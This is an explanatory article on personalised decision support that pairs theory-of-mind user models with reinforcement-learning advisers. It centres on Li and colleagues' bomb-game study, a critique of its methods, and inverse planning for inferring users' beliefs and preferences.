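# Personalised decision support with theory-of-mind user models and explainable reinforcement learning

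## What the method combines, and the ideas it needs

Personalised decision support is computer advice tailored to the person receiving it. One version combines a model of the user with a program trained by trial and error. The user model estimates what the user believes and wants, and predicts what they will do next. The trained program selects the action that should bring the most reward. When this differs from the predicted action, the system recommends the program's action and gives a reason.

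Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling*, built such an adviser for a rescue game. A rescuer has limited time to deal with twelve bombs. At each bomb she sees its type, the distance to her teammates and the time left, and she either defuses it alone or calls the teammates over. Defusing the hardest type earns 10 points alone and 30 with help. Calling teammates takes extra time in proportion to their distance, but the screen does not show how much, so she has to learn that from experience.

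Suppose she is standing at one of the hardest bombs, far from her teammates, and is about to call them. To advise her well, the adviser needs to work out what she will do and why, whether something else would be better, and how to tell her in a way she can use. The ideas for solving these three problems come from different fields.

### What would be better

Whether she should call is the easiest of these to make precise. Researchers usually describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, define it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. It has these parts:

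- The states are the situations that can arise. In the game, a state is a bomb type, a distance and an amount of time left.
- The actions are the available choices: defuse alone, or call.
- The transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action. A call to distant teammates leads to a state with much less time left.
- The reward is the number that each action earns at once, here the points for the bomb.
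- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step away counts γ times its face value, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on.

"Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that still matters for the future. The state must therefore include the time left, because the same bomb at the same distance calls for different actions early and late in the game. Strictly, it should also include the number of bombs left, since the game ends once all twelve are gone.

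A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Always defuse alone" is a policy, though a crude one. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward to expect from that state onward if the policy makes every choice. The action value, written Q, is the total to expect after taking one particular action now and following the policy from then on:

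$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\right]$$

In an invented example, four hours remain and plenty of bombs are left, all of the hardest type. Defusing one takes an hour plus the time teammates need to arrive. The policy after the present choice is "always defuse alone", with no discounting (γ = 1).

| Extra time for a call | Q of defusing alone | Q of calling |
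| --- | --- | --- |
| Three hours | 10 + 30 = 40 | 30 + 0 = 30 |
| One hour | 10 + 30 = 40 | 30 + 20 = 50 |

If the teammates are far away, the call uses up all four hours, so the rescuer gains 30 points but gives up 40. The call is worthwhile when they are nearby. An action's value also depends on the policy that follows it. If nearby teammates stay nearby and the rescuer can call them a second time, the first call is worth 60 points rather than 50.

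The discount factor can also change which action is better. At γ = 0 only the present bomb counts, so calling is better at any distance, by 30 points to 10. In the three-hour case, defusing alone is better only when γ exceeds about 0.81. Which action is better therefore depends on the stated reward and discount. If the designers leave something out of the reward, such as the danger to the teammates on their way over, the recommendations won't reflect it.

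### How a program learns a policy, and why it gives no reasons

In a game this small, a designer who knew the transition function could simply compute the best action in every state. Reinforcement learning is for the case where nobody has written the transitions down, or where there are too many states to list. The program plays the game over and over and improves its estimates from what happens. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of Q for each state and action, and after every move shifts the estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

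$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here α sets the size of the shift and s′ is the next state. Early in training, calling distant teammates looks better than defusing alone, with an estimate of 30 points against 10. Over many games, the estimate for defusing alone rises as repeated updates carry back the points that the saved hours can earn. The program must sometimes try the action that currently looks worse for this to happen. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) describes the simplest scheme, which takes a random action with some small probability and the best-looking action otherwise. Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected total reward.

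When there are too many states for a table, a neural network replaces it, and the method is called deep reinforcement learning. The network takes in the state and outputs a number for each action, say 40 for defusing alone and 30 for calling. The adviser can base its recommendation directly on these numbers, in which case the expert policy is to pick the action with the highest one. But the numbers only rank the actions and don't explain the ranking. The network computes them by combining the distance, the bomb type and the time through a large number of weights, which training adjusted for reward alone. No single weight stands for "the teammates are too far away". Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, traces the opacity of these systems largely to such networks. He distinguishes two remedies: learning a policy in a form that people can read, such as a set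 of rules, or leaving the policy opaque and producing an explanation after training.

### What the user will do, and why

Predicting the rescuer is a different problem, because the adviser cannot observe what she thinks. The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) named the relevant ability "theory of mind", and defined it as attributing mental states to oneself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can see these states directly and because attributing them makes it possible to predict behaviour.

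Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a human actor struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. Premack and Woodruff favoured the interpretation that Sarah attributed to the actor both a purpose (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge (he knows how to get them). They also took seriously a simpler interpretation, which they called empathy, that Sarah understood the actor's purpose and then chose what she would do in his place, without attributing any knowledge to him.

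An adviser can take the same shortcut by using its own expert policy to predict what the rescuer will do. It would then predict that she will defuse the far-off bomb alone, since that is the better action. Its predictions would always match its recommendations, so it would never warn her about anything. To be useful, it has to model her as someone who may be wrong about the situation.

Developmental psychologists test for this with the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the story, a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves the room. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look when he comes back. A child who answers "in the drawer" has reported where the chocolate is, while answering "in the cupboard" requires the child to separate what Maxi believes from what is true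 and use his belief to predict what he will do.

The rescuer may hold a false belief, as Maxi does. If she believes that her teammates need one extra hour when they really need three, she uses the wrong row of the table. She expects 50 points from calling and 40 from going on alone, so she calls, which is sound reasoning given what she believes.

But a false belief is only one possible cause. Another rescuer might know about the three hours but dislike facing a bomb alone so much that company is worth 15 points to her. She compares 45 with 40 and calls too. In terms of the decision process, a belief is the user's version of the state and transitions, and a preference is the user's version of the reward. The two rescuers behave identically but need different treatment. A sentence about travel time would correct the first rescuer's false belief. The second would learn nothing from it, and it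 is not obvious that she is making a mistake. Some cases fit neither label well, such as a player who knows about the delay and wants the points but never thinks past the bomb in front of her.

An adviser cannot tell from a single call to the teammates which of these people it is dealing with. It could start to find out by telling the user the travel time and watching whether she changes her mind.

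### Why the user keeps the decision

If the expert policy is good enough to play alone, why should the program advise a person instead? *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Scott Morton, 1971), an early work in the field, sorts decisions by how much of them can be specified in advance. A decision is fully structured if rules can detect the problem, generate the possible solutions and select the best one. A computer can handle such a decision alone, as in the paper's example of reordering stock when demand, delivery times and costs are all well known. In an unstructured decision, a person has to supply judgement and often has to work out what the problem is.

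Scott Morton (1978), in *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, distinguished computers that make decisions from computers that support them. He saw decision support as suited to tasks that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone, with the manager still involved and able to override the system. In chess, for example, a computer could offer a player a library of strong openings and take over the endgame by exhaustive search, but in the middle game, where programs were then weak, it would only suggest moves and point out traps.

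Chess programs have since overtaken every human player in all phases of the game, so the example now shows that what counts as structured changes as programs improve. The bomb game is also structured by Gorry and Scott Morton's test, because a trained policy could handle all twelve bombs without a human rescuer. The game is interesting as a stand-in for work where the description of the state is incomplete. A rescuer in a real building may notice that a stairwell has collapsed or that a teammate is hurt, and neither fact is among the three variables that the policy receives. Leaving the decision to her lets her use that knowledge.

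### Predicting, explaining and changing a decision

An adviser of this kind does three things that are easy to confuse: it predicts the user, explains the policy, and tries to change a decision. Success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

A user model might predict nearly every choice the rescuer makes by recording that she always calls for the hardest bombs. That is enough to predict when she is about to call, but it doesn't help in deciding what to tell her. An explanation might have complete fidelity, meaning that it accurately reports what the expert policy computes, and still cite a fact she already knew. And she might change her decision because a message popped up and she did as it suggested, without taking in the explanation or learning anything she could use at the next bomb.

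Prediction, explanation and advice therefore need separate measures. A prediction can be checked against what the user did, and an explanation against how the policy behaves when the situation changes. Evaluating advice requires measuring at least both how often users follow it (adherence) and whether their results improve, because high adherence is good only if the advice is good.

### Overreliance and complementarity

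Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use "overreliance" to mean both accepting a system's output when it is wrong and handing over a decision that one should have kept. They stress that overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. To save effort, a tired user may follow an adviser she does not much trust. The opposite failure, underreliance, is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. A user who follows everything an accurate system recommends gets good results without meeting that standard.

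*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter count, in which overreliance occurs only if the user's first decision was right, the advice was wrong, and the user switched. When the first decision and the advice agree, nobody can infer reliance from the user's final decision. An adviser that gives advice before the user has chosen has only the user model's forecast of a first decision, so any errors in the forecast carry over to the count of switches.

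The hope behind all this is complementarity, where the user and the adviser together do better than either would alone. Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, call it complementary team performance. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) has a formal version, in terms of the errors that the human, the AI system and the team make on the same task. Complementarity holds when

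$$L_{HAI} < \min(L_H, L_{AI})$$

Outperforming both the user and the expert policy is much harder than helping the user. Suppose a rescuer scores 200 points alone, the policy scores 300 alone, and the rescuer scores 260 with advice. The advice has helped her a lot, but the team still does worse than the policy alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" for a gain over the unaided person and "synergy" for a gain over both the person and the AI alone.

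A little algebra shows how demanding complementarity is. Take a task with two actions, one of them right, and let the adviser be wrong in a share *e* of decisions. The user rejects wrong advice with probability *c* and right advice with probability *o*. The team's error rate is then e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o, which is below the adviser's own error rate only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,o$$

If an adviser is right nine times in ten, the user can outperform it only by rejecting bad advice at more than nine times the rate at which they reject good advice. A user who always complies has *c* and *o* both equal to zero and performs exactly as well as the adviser. If the expert policy is optimal for the game, *e* is zero and no user can improve on it. Complementarity is possible only if the policy gets some decisions wrong, for instance because its state omits the collapsed stairwell, and the user can recognise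 those decisions when they arise.

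## A complete system and its first test with people

Li and colleagues' adviser for the bomb game has an expert policy, a user model and an "intervention manager", a program that compares the two and writes the messages. The expert policy comes from deep reinforcement learning, but any training method that produced a good policy would work. The user model and the choice of message distinguish the adviser from an ordinary game-playing program that displays text.

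### A user model with four variables

The user model is a Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows between them, and a table of probabilities for each variable. Here the variables are the bomb type, the distance to teammates, the time left and the user's action. An arrow from time to action means that the chance of the user calling for help depends on the time left. Without that arrow, the network predicts the same action early and late in the game if the bomb type and distance are the same.

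Li and colleagues treat the arrows as a record of what the user takes into account. Suppose the rescuer calls her teammates at nearly every bomb of the hardest type, regardless of distance or time. Her network would have only one arrow into the action, from the bomb type, and the adviser would infer that she overlooks distance and time.

The adviser has to learn from her choices which arrows to draw. It gives each candidate network a score and searches for the network with the highest one. Wray Buntine proposed the score, called BDeu, in 1991. It belongs to a family of scores that Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering, in *Learning Bayesian Networks* (1995), developed to combine an expert's prior knowledge with data. Silander, Kontkanen and Myllymäki (2012), in *On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure to the Equivalent Sample Size Parameter*, write out the formula for BDeu. For a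 single variable such as the action, it is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{q} \frac{\Gamma(\alpha/q)}{\Gamma(\alpha/q + N_j)} \prod_{k=1}^{r} \frac{\Gamma(\alpha/(qr) + N_{jk})}{\Gamma(\alpha/(qr))}$$

Here *q* is the number of situations that the arrows into the action distinguish, and *r* is the number of actions (two). N_jk is the number of times the user took action *k* in situation *j*, and N_j is the total for that situation. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The "equivalent sample size", α, is the number of imaginary rounds, spread evenly over all the possibilities, that the designer adds before any real data come in.

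The resulting score is the probability of the user's observed choices if those arrows are right, averaged over all the probability tables that the arrows permit. Adding an arrow splits the same rounds into smaller groups, which raises the score only if the groups differ enough from one another.

The table uses invented counts for a player whose calls depend somewhat on the time left. It shows how many times more probable her choices are under a network with an arrow from time to action than under one without it. Values above 1 are evidence for the arrow.

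| Calls early in the game | Calls late in the game | α = 1 | α = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0.49 | 1.13 |
| 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4.1 | 4.9 |

The first two rows describe the same habit, but at α = 4 the arrow appears only after twice as many rounds. So a missing arrow may mean that the user ignores the time, or that the adviser has not seen enough of her. The textbook chapter *Structure Learning* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which one variable weakly influences another. A network with no arrows outscores the true one until there are about 5,000 samples, whereas a participant in the bomb study played at most 144 rounds.

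The second row also shows that whether the arrow appears depends on α, which is a setting and not a fact about the player. Silander and colleagues found the same dependence in a dataset of 345 medical records, where eight values of α between 0.01 and 13 produced eight different best networks, with one to eight arrows. They knew of no generally accepted rule for choosing α, and Li and colleagues do not report the value they used.

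The adviser searches for the best network by hill climbing. It starts from one network, tries every change that adds, removes or reverses a single arrow, moves to the best-scoring result, and stops when no such change improves the score. The search can stop at a network that scores better than its neighbours but worse than a quite different network. This matters little here, because four variables allow only 543 networks and the adviser could score them all. With ten variables, there would be about 4 × 10¹⁸ networks, too many to score.

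Data alone can't settle the direction of a lone arrow between two variables, because BDeu gives both directions the same score. Li and colleagues combine the search with expert knowledge about the task, though they don't say which arrows it determines. An obvious use would be to forbid arrows from the action to the bomb type, since the bomb type is set before the user chooses an action.

### Keeping up with a user who is learning

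Heckerman and colleagues assume that the process behind the data does not change over time. This assumption fails when a person is learning a game, because her play changes, and it changes faster if the adviser succeeds in teaching her. Li and colleagues therefore use an observation window, so that the adviser learns the arrows only from the most recent *w* rounds. A short window follows the user's changes closely but, as the table suggests, will miss weak habits.

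When more than *w* rounds have come in, the adviser runs the search again. If the arrows have changed, it replaces the old probability tables with new ones estimated by maximum likelihood, which uses the observed proportions. If the arrows are the same, it adjusts the tables after each round with a Bayesian estimator, which adds imaginary counts to the observed ones. If a user has met a situation twice and called both times, maximum likelihood puts the chance of another call at 100%. With one imaginary round of each action, the Bayesian estimate is 75%.

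This matters because the adviser intervenes only when it is confident. Just after the arrows change, a table based on one or two rounds can give the adviser complete confidence about what the user will do.

The adviser also resets its confidence threshold at each search, choosing the one that gives the highest prediction accuracy on the stored rounds. It has just fitted the arrows to those same rounds, so this accuracy is probably higher than its accuracy on new rounds.

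Anyone rebuilding the user model would have to guess at some details. The text describes a moving window, which would let the adviser reconsider the arrows every round. The pseudo-code instead fills a memory, searches once and empties it, so the arrows could change only once per *w* rounds or so. It also empties the memory before re-estimating the probability tables from it, which leaves no data to estimate them from. This looks like a mistake in the order of the lines rather than a flaw in the system people used. The paper also gives no value for *w*, so a reader can't work out how much evidence supported a typical arrow.

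### One round, from observation to message

As in the earlier example, the rescuer has four hours left and teammates are three extra hours away. Four bombs remain, all of the hardest type. The numbers are again invented, but the steps come from Li and colleagues.

The adviser first predicts, with 90% confidence, that she will call, because her network has only the arrow from bomb type and she has called at nine of the last ten bombs of this type. The expert policy would defuse the bomb alone, which is worth 40 points, compared with 30 for calling. The adviser intervenes only if its confidence exceeds the threshold and the predicted action differs from the policy's. If the threshold is 80%, both conditions hold and the adviser intervenes.

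The rule takes no account of how much the mistake would cost. A predicted loss of one point triggers a message as readily as a loss of ten. (Other rules weigh the cost, and a later section, "Deciding when to intervene and what to recommend", compares them.)

Next the adviser needs a reason. It looks for a counterfactual state, meaning a similar situation in which the policy would have chosen differently. Starting from the present state *s*, it changes one feature *q* at a time, in steps, and counts the steps *b* until the policy's choice flips:

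$$s' = s + b\,e_q$$

where e_q is a vector with a one in the place of feature *q* and zeros elsewhere. The fewer steps a feature needs, the more important it is to this decision. Suppose the designers record the time left in two-hour blocks and the travel time in one-hour blocks. With two more hours on the clock, the rescuer could call and still defuse two bombs alone, for 50 points against 40, so the time left flips the choice in one step. The travel time has to fall from three hours to one before calling wins, which takes two steps. An easier bomb gives her less reason to call, so changing the type never flips the choice.

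The adviser then compares this ranking with her network and picks the most important feature that has no arrow to her action. In this example, that feature is time. A template turns the recommendation and the feature into English text above the payoff table, and a pop-up draws her attention to it. The text begins "Consider soloing this round. Calling for help may cost too much time" and continues with a warning that she would get to fewer bombs. She then makes her own choice, and the adviser adds it to the data for her user model.

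The ranking depends on the size of the steps. If the designers had recorded the time left in one-hour blocks too, time and distance would tie at two steps each, and the adviser would need another way to choose between them. One-hour blocks would also allow a closer counterfactual that the search does not test. With both one more hour left and teammates one hour nearer, calling is worth 50 points against 40. Li and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation by the smallest difference from the present state, but a search that changes one feature at a time can miss that difference when two features jointly affect the choice.

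The search selects a topic, and the template supplies a general remark about it. The rescuer never sees the counterfactual, so she isn't told that calling would be right with two more hours left. Whether people would do better with the full counterfactual depends on how they use explanations.

Looking for missing arrows also detects only one kind of mistake, ignoring a feature altogether. The player who underestimates the travel time may still weigh distance carefully, calling when teammates are close and going alone when they are very far, but use the wrong cut-off. Her choices then vary with distance, so the network has the arrow and the adviser treats distance as something she already considers. The adviser may well predict her wrong choice, but it would have to explain the policy's choice by some other feature, or by none. Li and colleagues don't say what the message contains if no important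 feature is missing. The network models which facts a person's choices respond to but has no separate variables for beliefs and wishes, so it is a theory of mind only in a limited sense. Richer user models are designed to infer the beliefs themselves ("Inferring what a user believes and wants").

### The study

Li and colleagues recruited 247 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the 214 who finished the task and passed the attention checks. Each participant read detailed instructions and played 12 games. The first three were for training and the other nine supplied the data. Random assignment put each person into one of four groups:

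| Group | When advice came | Recommended action | Reason or tip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | When the predicted action differed from the policy's | Yes | Important feature missing from the user's network |
| Randomly timed advice | In a random 9.5% of rounds | Yes | Most important feature for the policy |
| Tips only | Depending on the last action | No | General strategy tips |
| No advice | Never | No | None |

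The 9.5% matches how often the full system intervened. Nine games have at most 108 rounds, so a participant in either group received at most about ten recommendations.

The researchers first checked the user model's predictions, using only the group without advice. The model predicted 86.4% of actions correctly, compared with 75.5% for gradient boosting, 75.0% for logistic regression, 67.3% for a decision tree and 63.6% for a neural network.

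The eleven-point gap is weaker evidence for the user model's method than it appears. The researchers tested generalisation by dividing participants into ten groups, and they attribute the model's lead mainly to personalisation, since it keeps updating on the choices of the person it predicts. A fairer comparison would be with a logistic regression refitted to each person's recent rounds. The researchers also credit the updating of the confidence threshold. If the model could skip rounds in which its confidence was low, that alone would raise its accuracy, but the researchers do not report whether all rounds counted. They also do not report how often people chose the more common action, so readers cannot tell how accurate it would have been to predict that action every time.

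Still, the result supports the claim that a few variables and a person's own recent history are enough to predict most of that person's choices in this game. An adviser needs to make such predictions to time its advice.

Across all groups, scores rose over the nine games (F(8, 1680) = 2.45, p = .01), and they differed between groups (F(3, 210) = 3.34, p = .02). In follow-up tests, the full system's group scored higher than each of the other three (all p < .05). Li and colleagues plot the scores as learning curves but do not report group averages or effect sizes. Estimated from the F value, group membership accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in average score between participants, which is a small to moderate effect from one message per game.

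I̶t̶ The follow-up tests deserve some caution.

The paper calls them paired t-tests, which are for repeated measurements of the same people, not separate groups, so the intended word is probably "pairwise". It mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. A common correction for three comparisons would require p below about .017, but the paper reports only "below .05", so readers can't tell whether the results would pass.

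### Did people follow the advice, and did it stick?

Users of the full system took the recommended action in 86.9% of the rounds where they got advice, compared with 90.1% for randomly timed advice. The lower figure is more meaningful because, as Li and colleagues point out, randomly timed advice often recommends what the user was about to do anyway, and these cases count as adherence. The full system intervened only when it predicted that the user would do something else. If its predictions were about as accurate in these rounds as in the group without advice, users would have taken the recommended action unprompted in about 14% of them, which leaves at least 73% in which users changed their minds. This estimate is rough because the model may be less accurate in the rounds where it predicts a mistake.

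High adherence was also harmless here, because the advice came from a policy trained on this game. Li and colleagues did not test how users would respond to bad advice, so the study provides no evidence about overreliance. It can't show complementarity either, because they do not report the expert policy's score when it plays alone, and the users had no information that the policy lacked.

The difference in the messages' lasting effects was more striking. Li and colleagues compared each user's network before and after a message and checked whether the arrow that the message emphasised had appeared. For a message about time, for example, they looked for an arrow from time to action. By this measure, 48.1% of the full system's messages had a lasting effect, against 22.7% of the randomly timed ones. They take this as evidence that the explanations changed how people thought about the task.

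The same user model was used to choose each message and to measure whether it succeeded. The full system always picks a feature whose arrow is missing from the user's network, so an arrow can always appear. Randomly timed advice names the policy's most important feature, whether or not the user already considers it. The paper's description does not make clear whether an arrow that was already there counted as a success. If it did not, many of the randomly timed messages could not succeed. For example, if 53% of them named a feature already in the user's network, the overall success rate of 22.7% would mean a rate of about 48% among the rest, and the difference between the groups would vanish. If arrows already present did count, the bias would favour the randomly timed advice, and the full system's lead would be more impressive than it looks.

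Because each network is based on so few rounds, some arrows will also be missing by chance and will appear at the next search regardless of what the user has read. Li and colleagues had the data to measure how often this happens in the group without advice, but they do not report the rate, so there is no baseline for the 48.1%.

Following advice can also create the arrow directly. The adviser adds every choice to the user's data, including choices made on its own recommendation. If a user goes alone late in the game because a pop-up told her to, her data will look a little more like that of someone who watches the clock. This effect is probably small at one message per game, but it biases the data toward the result. Asking participants what they consider, or having them play further games with the adviser switched off, would be a cleaner test.

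### What produced the higher scores?

The full system beat randomly timed advice, but the two differ in more than one way. The full system chose its moments, and it also chose its reasons to fit the user. Either could explain the higher scores. My own reading of

 the numbers leans towards timing, because a recommendation can only raise a score in a round where the user would otherwise have gone wrong, and random timing wastes much of its small allowance on rounds where she would not.

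No group received well-timed recommendations without a reason, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the explanation. A bare "Defuse this one alone" at the right moment might have worked just as well. The study also cannot show whether fitting the reason to the person helps, because no group received well-timed advice with a reason chosen without regard to the user's network.

The tips-only group does not fill the gap, although Li and colleagues label it as having the theory-of-mind component alone. Its members got no recommendation, and their tips were based on their last action, not on a forecast of the next one. When this group scores lower than the full-system group, the cause could be the missing recommendation, the vaguer content or the timing.

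The study also leaves open whether the user model needs to be personal. An adviser could predict mistakes with a single model of the average player, such as the logistic regression that got 75% of actions right. It would time some messages badly, but perhaps not enough to lower scores. An even simpler adviser could wait for the user to make a mistake and then advise her at the next similar bomb. The study tested neither adviser, so the main evidence for giving each user a separate Bayesian network is its prediction accuracy.

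In the discussion, Li and colleagues say that participants who followed the recommendations earned more in the short term. They give no figures, and people who follow advice may differ from people who don't. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is much better evidence, and it supports a narrower conclusion, that the complete system helped people play this game more than three simpler alternatives did.

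It is uncertain how far that applies to other tasks. The game has three variables and only two actions, so the adviser's recommendation is always the opposite of the user's predicted action. Li and colleagues describe the method as independent of the task and the type of policy, but they tested it on one task. They acknowledge that their searches for counterfactual states and network arrows rely on assumptions about how to weigh the features and how the features are distributed, and suggest that optimisation methods could remove these assumptions. They also acknowledge that they tested only an abstract problem with the Markov property and discrete actions, while many real decisions are continuous and more complex.

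### Later work

Li and colleagues presented the study at an IEEE conference in Honolulu in October 2023. Nobody appears to have repeated it since. The first author's publication list, which runs to 2025, contains no replication or direct extension, though it includes a companion paper from the same conference on interventions for whole teams. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) also addresses team interventions, with a system that coaches teams during a task.

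The closest later experiment is in *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* (Andriella, Falcone and Rossi, 2024), where a robot helped visitors at a technology fair find matching pairs among 24 face-down cards. Here, reinforcement learning was used to choose how much help to give, from none to naming the exact card, rather than which move was best. A simple user model then selected the card to hint at, based on the assumption that a player who keeps turning over the same card is looking for its match. The robot gave this as its reason ("You have seen shark several times").

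Of the 56 people in the analysis, half played with this robot. The other half played with a robot that had the same learned policy for how much to help, but picked the card for its first hint at random and never gave reasons. Players with the user-modelling robot followed 92% of its suggestions for the first card of a turn, compared with 86% in the other group. They finished in 159 seconds on average rather than 187, took 55 turns rather than 58, and received somewhat less help per turn.

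These results agree with those of Li and colleagues but don't resolve the main doubt about them. The better hints came with more explanation, and Andriella and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have responded to the explanation instead of the user model. The timing of the help was fixed, so the experiment didn't test choosing when to help. The statistical evidence is also weak because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them, and the difference in turns (t = 1.71) is significant only in a one-sided test. They call their findings indicative and ask for confirmation in larger studies.

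*Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes a theoretical framework in which a system keeps explicit hypotheses about the user's mental states, tracks how uncertain each one is, and revises them from one encounter to the next. An adviser could use it to record that a missing arrow is based on only a dozen rounds. The framework has not yet been tested with users, and the paper lists unwarranted confidence in inferred mental states as one of its risks.

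## Inferring what a user believes and wants

The Bayesian network in the bomb game cannot distinguish a player who misjudges the travel time from one who would give up points for company. To tell these players apart, an adviser needs a model of how beliefs and wishes lead to choices, which it can then use in reverse to infer a player's beliefs and wishes from their choices.

### Planning in reverse

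Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed this approach in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) to explain how people understand one another. Planning uses a goal and a description of the world to produce actions. Inverse planning infers the goal from the actions, by assuming that the person chose them more or less sensibly and working out which goals would have made them likely. Computer scientists call the task of recovering a whole reward function in this way inverse reinforcement learning.

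People slip, so the model can't assume perfect choices. It usually assumes a "softmax" rule, under which an action is more probable the better it looks, but no action is impossible:

$$P(a \mid s, m) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_m(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_m(s,a'))}$$

Here *m* is a hypothesis about the user's mind, such as "she wants only points and thinks the trip takes one hour". Q_m is the action value worked out from that hypothesis, whatever the facts are. The number β sets how reliably she picks the action that looks best to her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost never slips. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each hypothesis after *n* choices:

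$$P(m \mid a_1,\dots,a_n) \propto P(m) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid s_t, m)$$

Take the rescuer with four hours left and teammates three extra hours away. Suppose the adviser considers only two hypotheses, that she ignores time or that she weighs it, and starts by giving them equal probability. If she ignores time, only the present bomb counts, so calling looks worth 30 points and going alone 10. If she weighs it, calling is worth 30 and going alone 40. With β = 0.1, the softmax rule puts the probability of a call at 0.88 in the one case and 0.27 in the other, or roughly 0.9 and 0.3. She then calls at two such bombs:

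$$P(\text{ignores time} \mid \text{two calls}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2}{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^2} = 0.9$$

After one call, the probability that she ignores time was 0.75. If she went alone at a third bomb, it would drop to 0.56, because someone who ignores time would do that in only one case in ten.

These figures depend heavily on β, which the designer has to assume or estimate. At β = 0.01, the same two calls raise the probability only to 0.57. At β = 1, a single call makes it practically certain that she ignores time. If β is set too high, the adviser will draw firm conclusions about people from their mistakes.

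The calculation also compares only the hypotheses on the list. If the rescuer calls because she likes company, and that possibility isn't listed, the calculation raises the probability of "ignores time" instead. Baker and colleagues call the inverse problem ill-posed for this kind of reason. Many states of mind could explain a few actions, so the answer relies on strong prior knowledge of what people tend to want.

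In their first experiment, sixteen participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals, and rated at various points how likely each goal was. A model in which the dot keeps one goal throughout had a correlation of 0.82 with the average ratings. Letting the goal change occasionally raised this to 0.97, but a crude rule that the dot is probably heading for whatever it last moved toward reached 0.96. The planning model did better mainly where the latest moves were ambiguous but the earlier route was informative, for example because the dot had gone around a wall instead of through a gap that led straight to one of the goals.

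An adviser should therefore allow for changing goals, much as Li and colleagues' observation window allows for changing habits. But the correlations measure agreement with human observers, so they are evidence that people reason about each other in roughly this way, and weaker evidence that the conclusions would be right about a real person.

### A false belief or an unusual preference?

The maze models assume that the dot knows the maze. If an adviser similarly assumed that a rescuer knew the travel time when she had it wrong, it could attribute her decision only to carelessness or a liking for company.

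Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, dropped the assumption. In one of their scenarios, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. He can see the Korean truck, but a building hides the other parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. From this walk alone, participants inferred a preference and a false belief: he liked Mexican food best, and he had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, although it wasn't on campus that day.

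The researchers' model produces the same inference. It assumes the student sees only what is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs from what he sees, and then plans by the softmax rule with a small penalty for each step. It scores starting beliefs and preferences jointly. A version that assumed the student knew where every truck was could not reproduce the participants' judgements.

The walk is so informative because the student discovers the truth halfway and reacts to it. In the bomb game, an adviser may wait a long time for such a moment. The misinformed rescuer wants only points but believes that the trip takes one extra hour, while the sociable one knows that it takes three. If company is worth 20 points to the sociable rescuer (a little more than before), then with four hours left both expect 50 points from calling and 40 from going alone. The two hypotheses predict a call with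 equal probability, so no number of calls will shift the odds between them. Starting with more time doesn't help either, since each additional hour left adds 10 points to both options for both rescuers.

With only three hours left, the two rescuers behave differently. The misinformed rescuer expects 40 points from calling and 30 from going alone, so she still tends to call. The sociable rescuer knows that help would arrive too late and goes alone. Behaviour can therefore distinguish a false belief from a preference, but only if a situation arises where the two lead to different choices and the adviser includes both among its hypotheses.

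Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2017 that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it. If an adviser may assume anything about how people go wrong, then any behaviour fits any preference. For example, a rescuer who always maximises her reward acts exactly like one who always minimises the opposite reward. Inverse planning avoids this problem by assuming that people choose fairly sensibly, so its conclusions are only as reliable as that assumption.

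The adviser can gather better evidence by telling the rescuer the travel time. At β = 0.1, the misinformed rescuer would then call with probability 0.27 and the sociable one with probability 0.73. If she calls again after the message, the probability that she is sociable rises from 0.5 to 0.73. This works only if she read and believed the message. Otherwise, the adviser will mistake a false belief for a preference.

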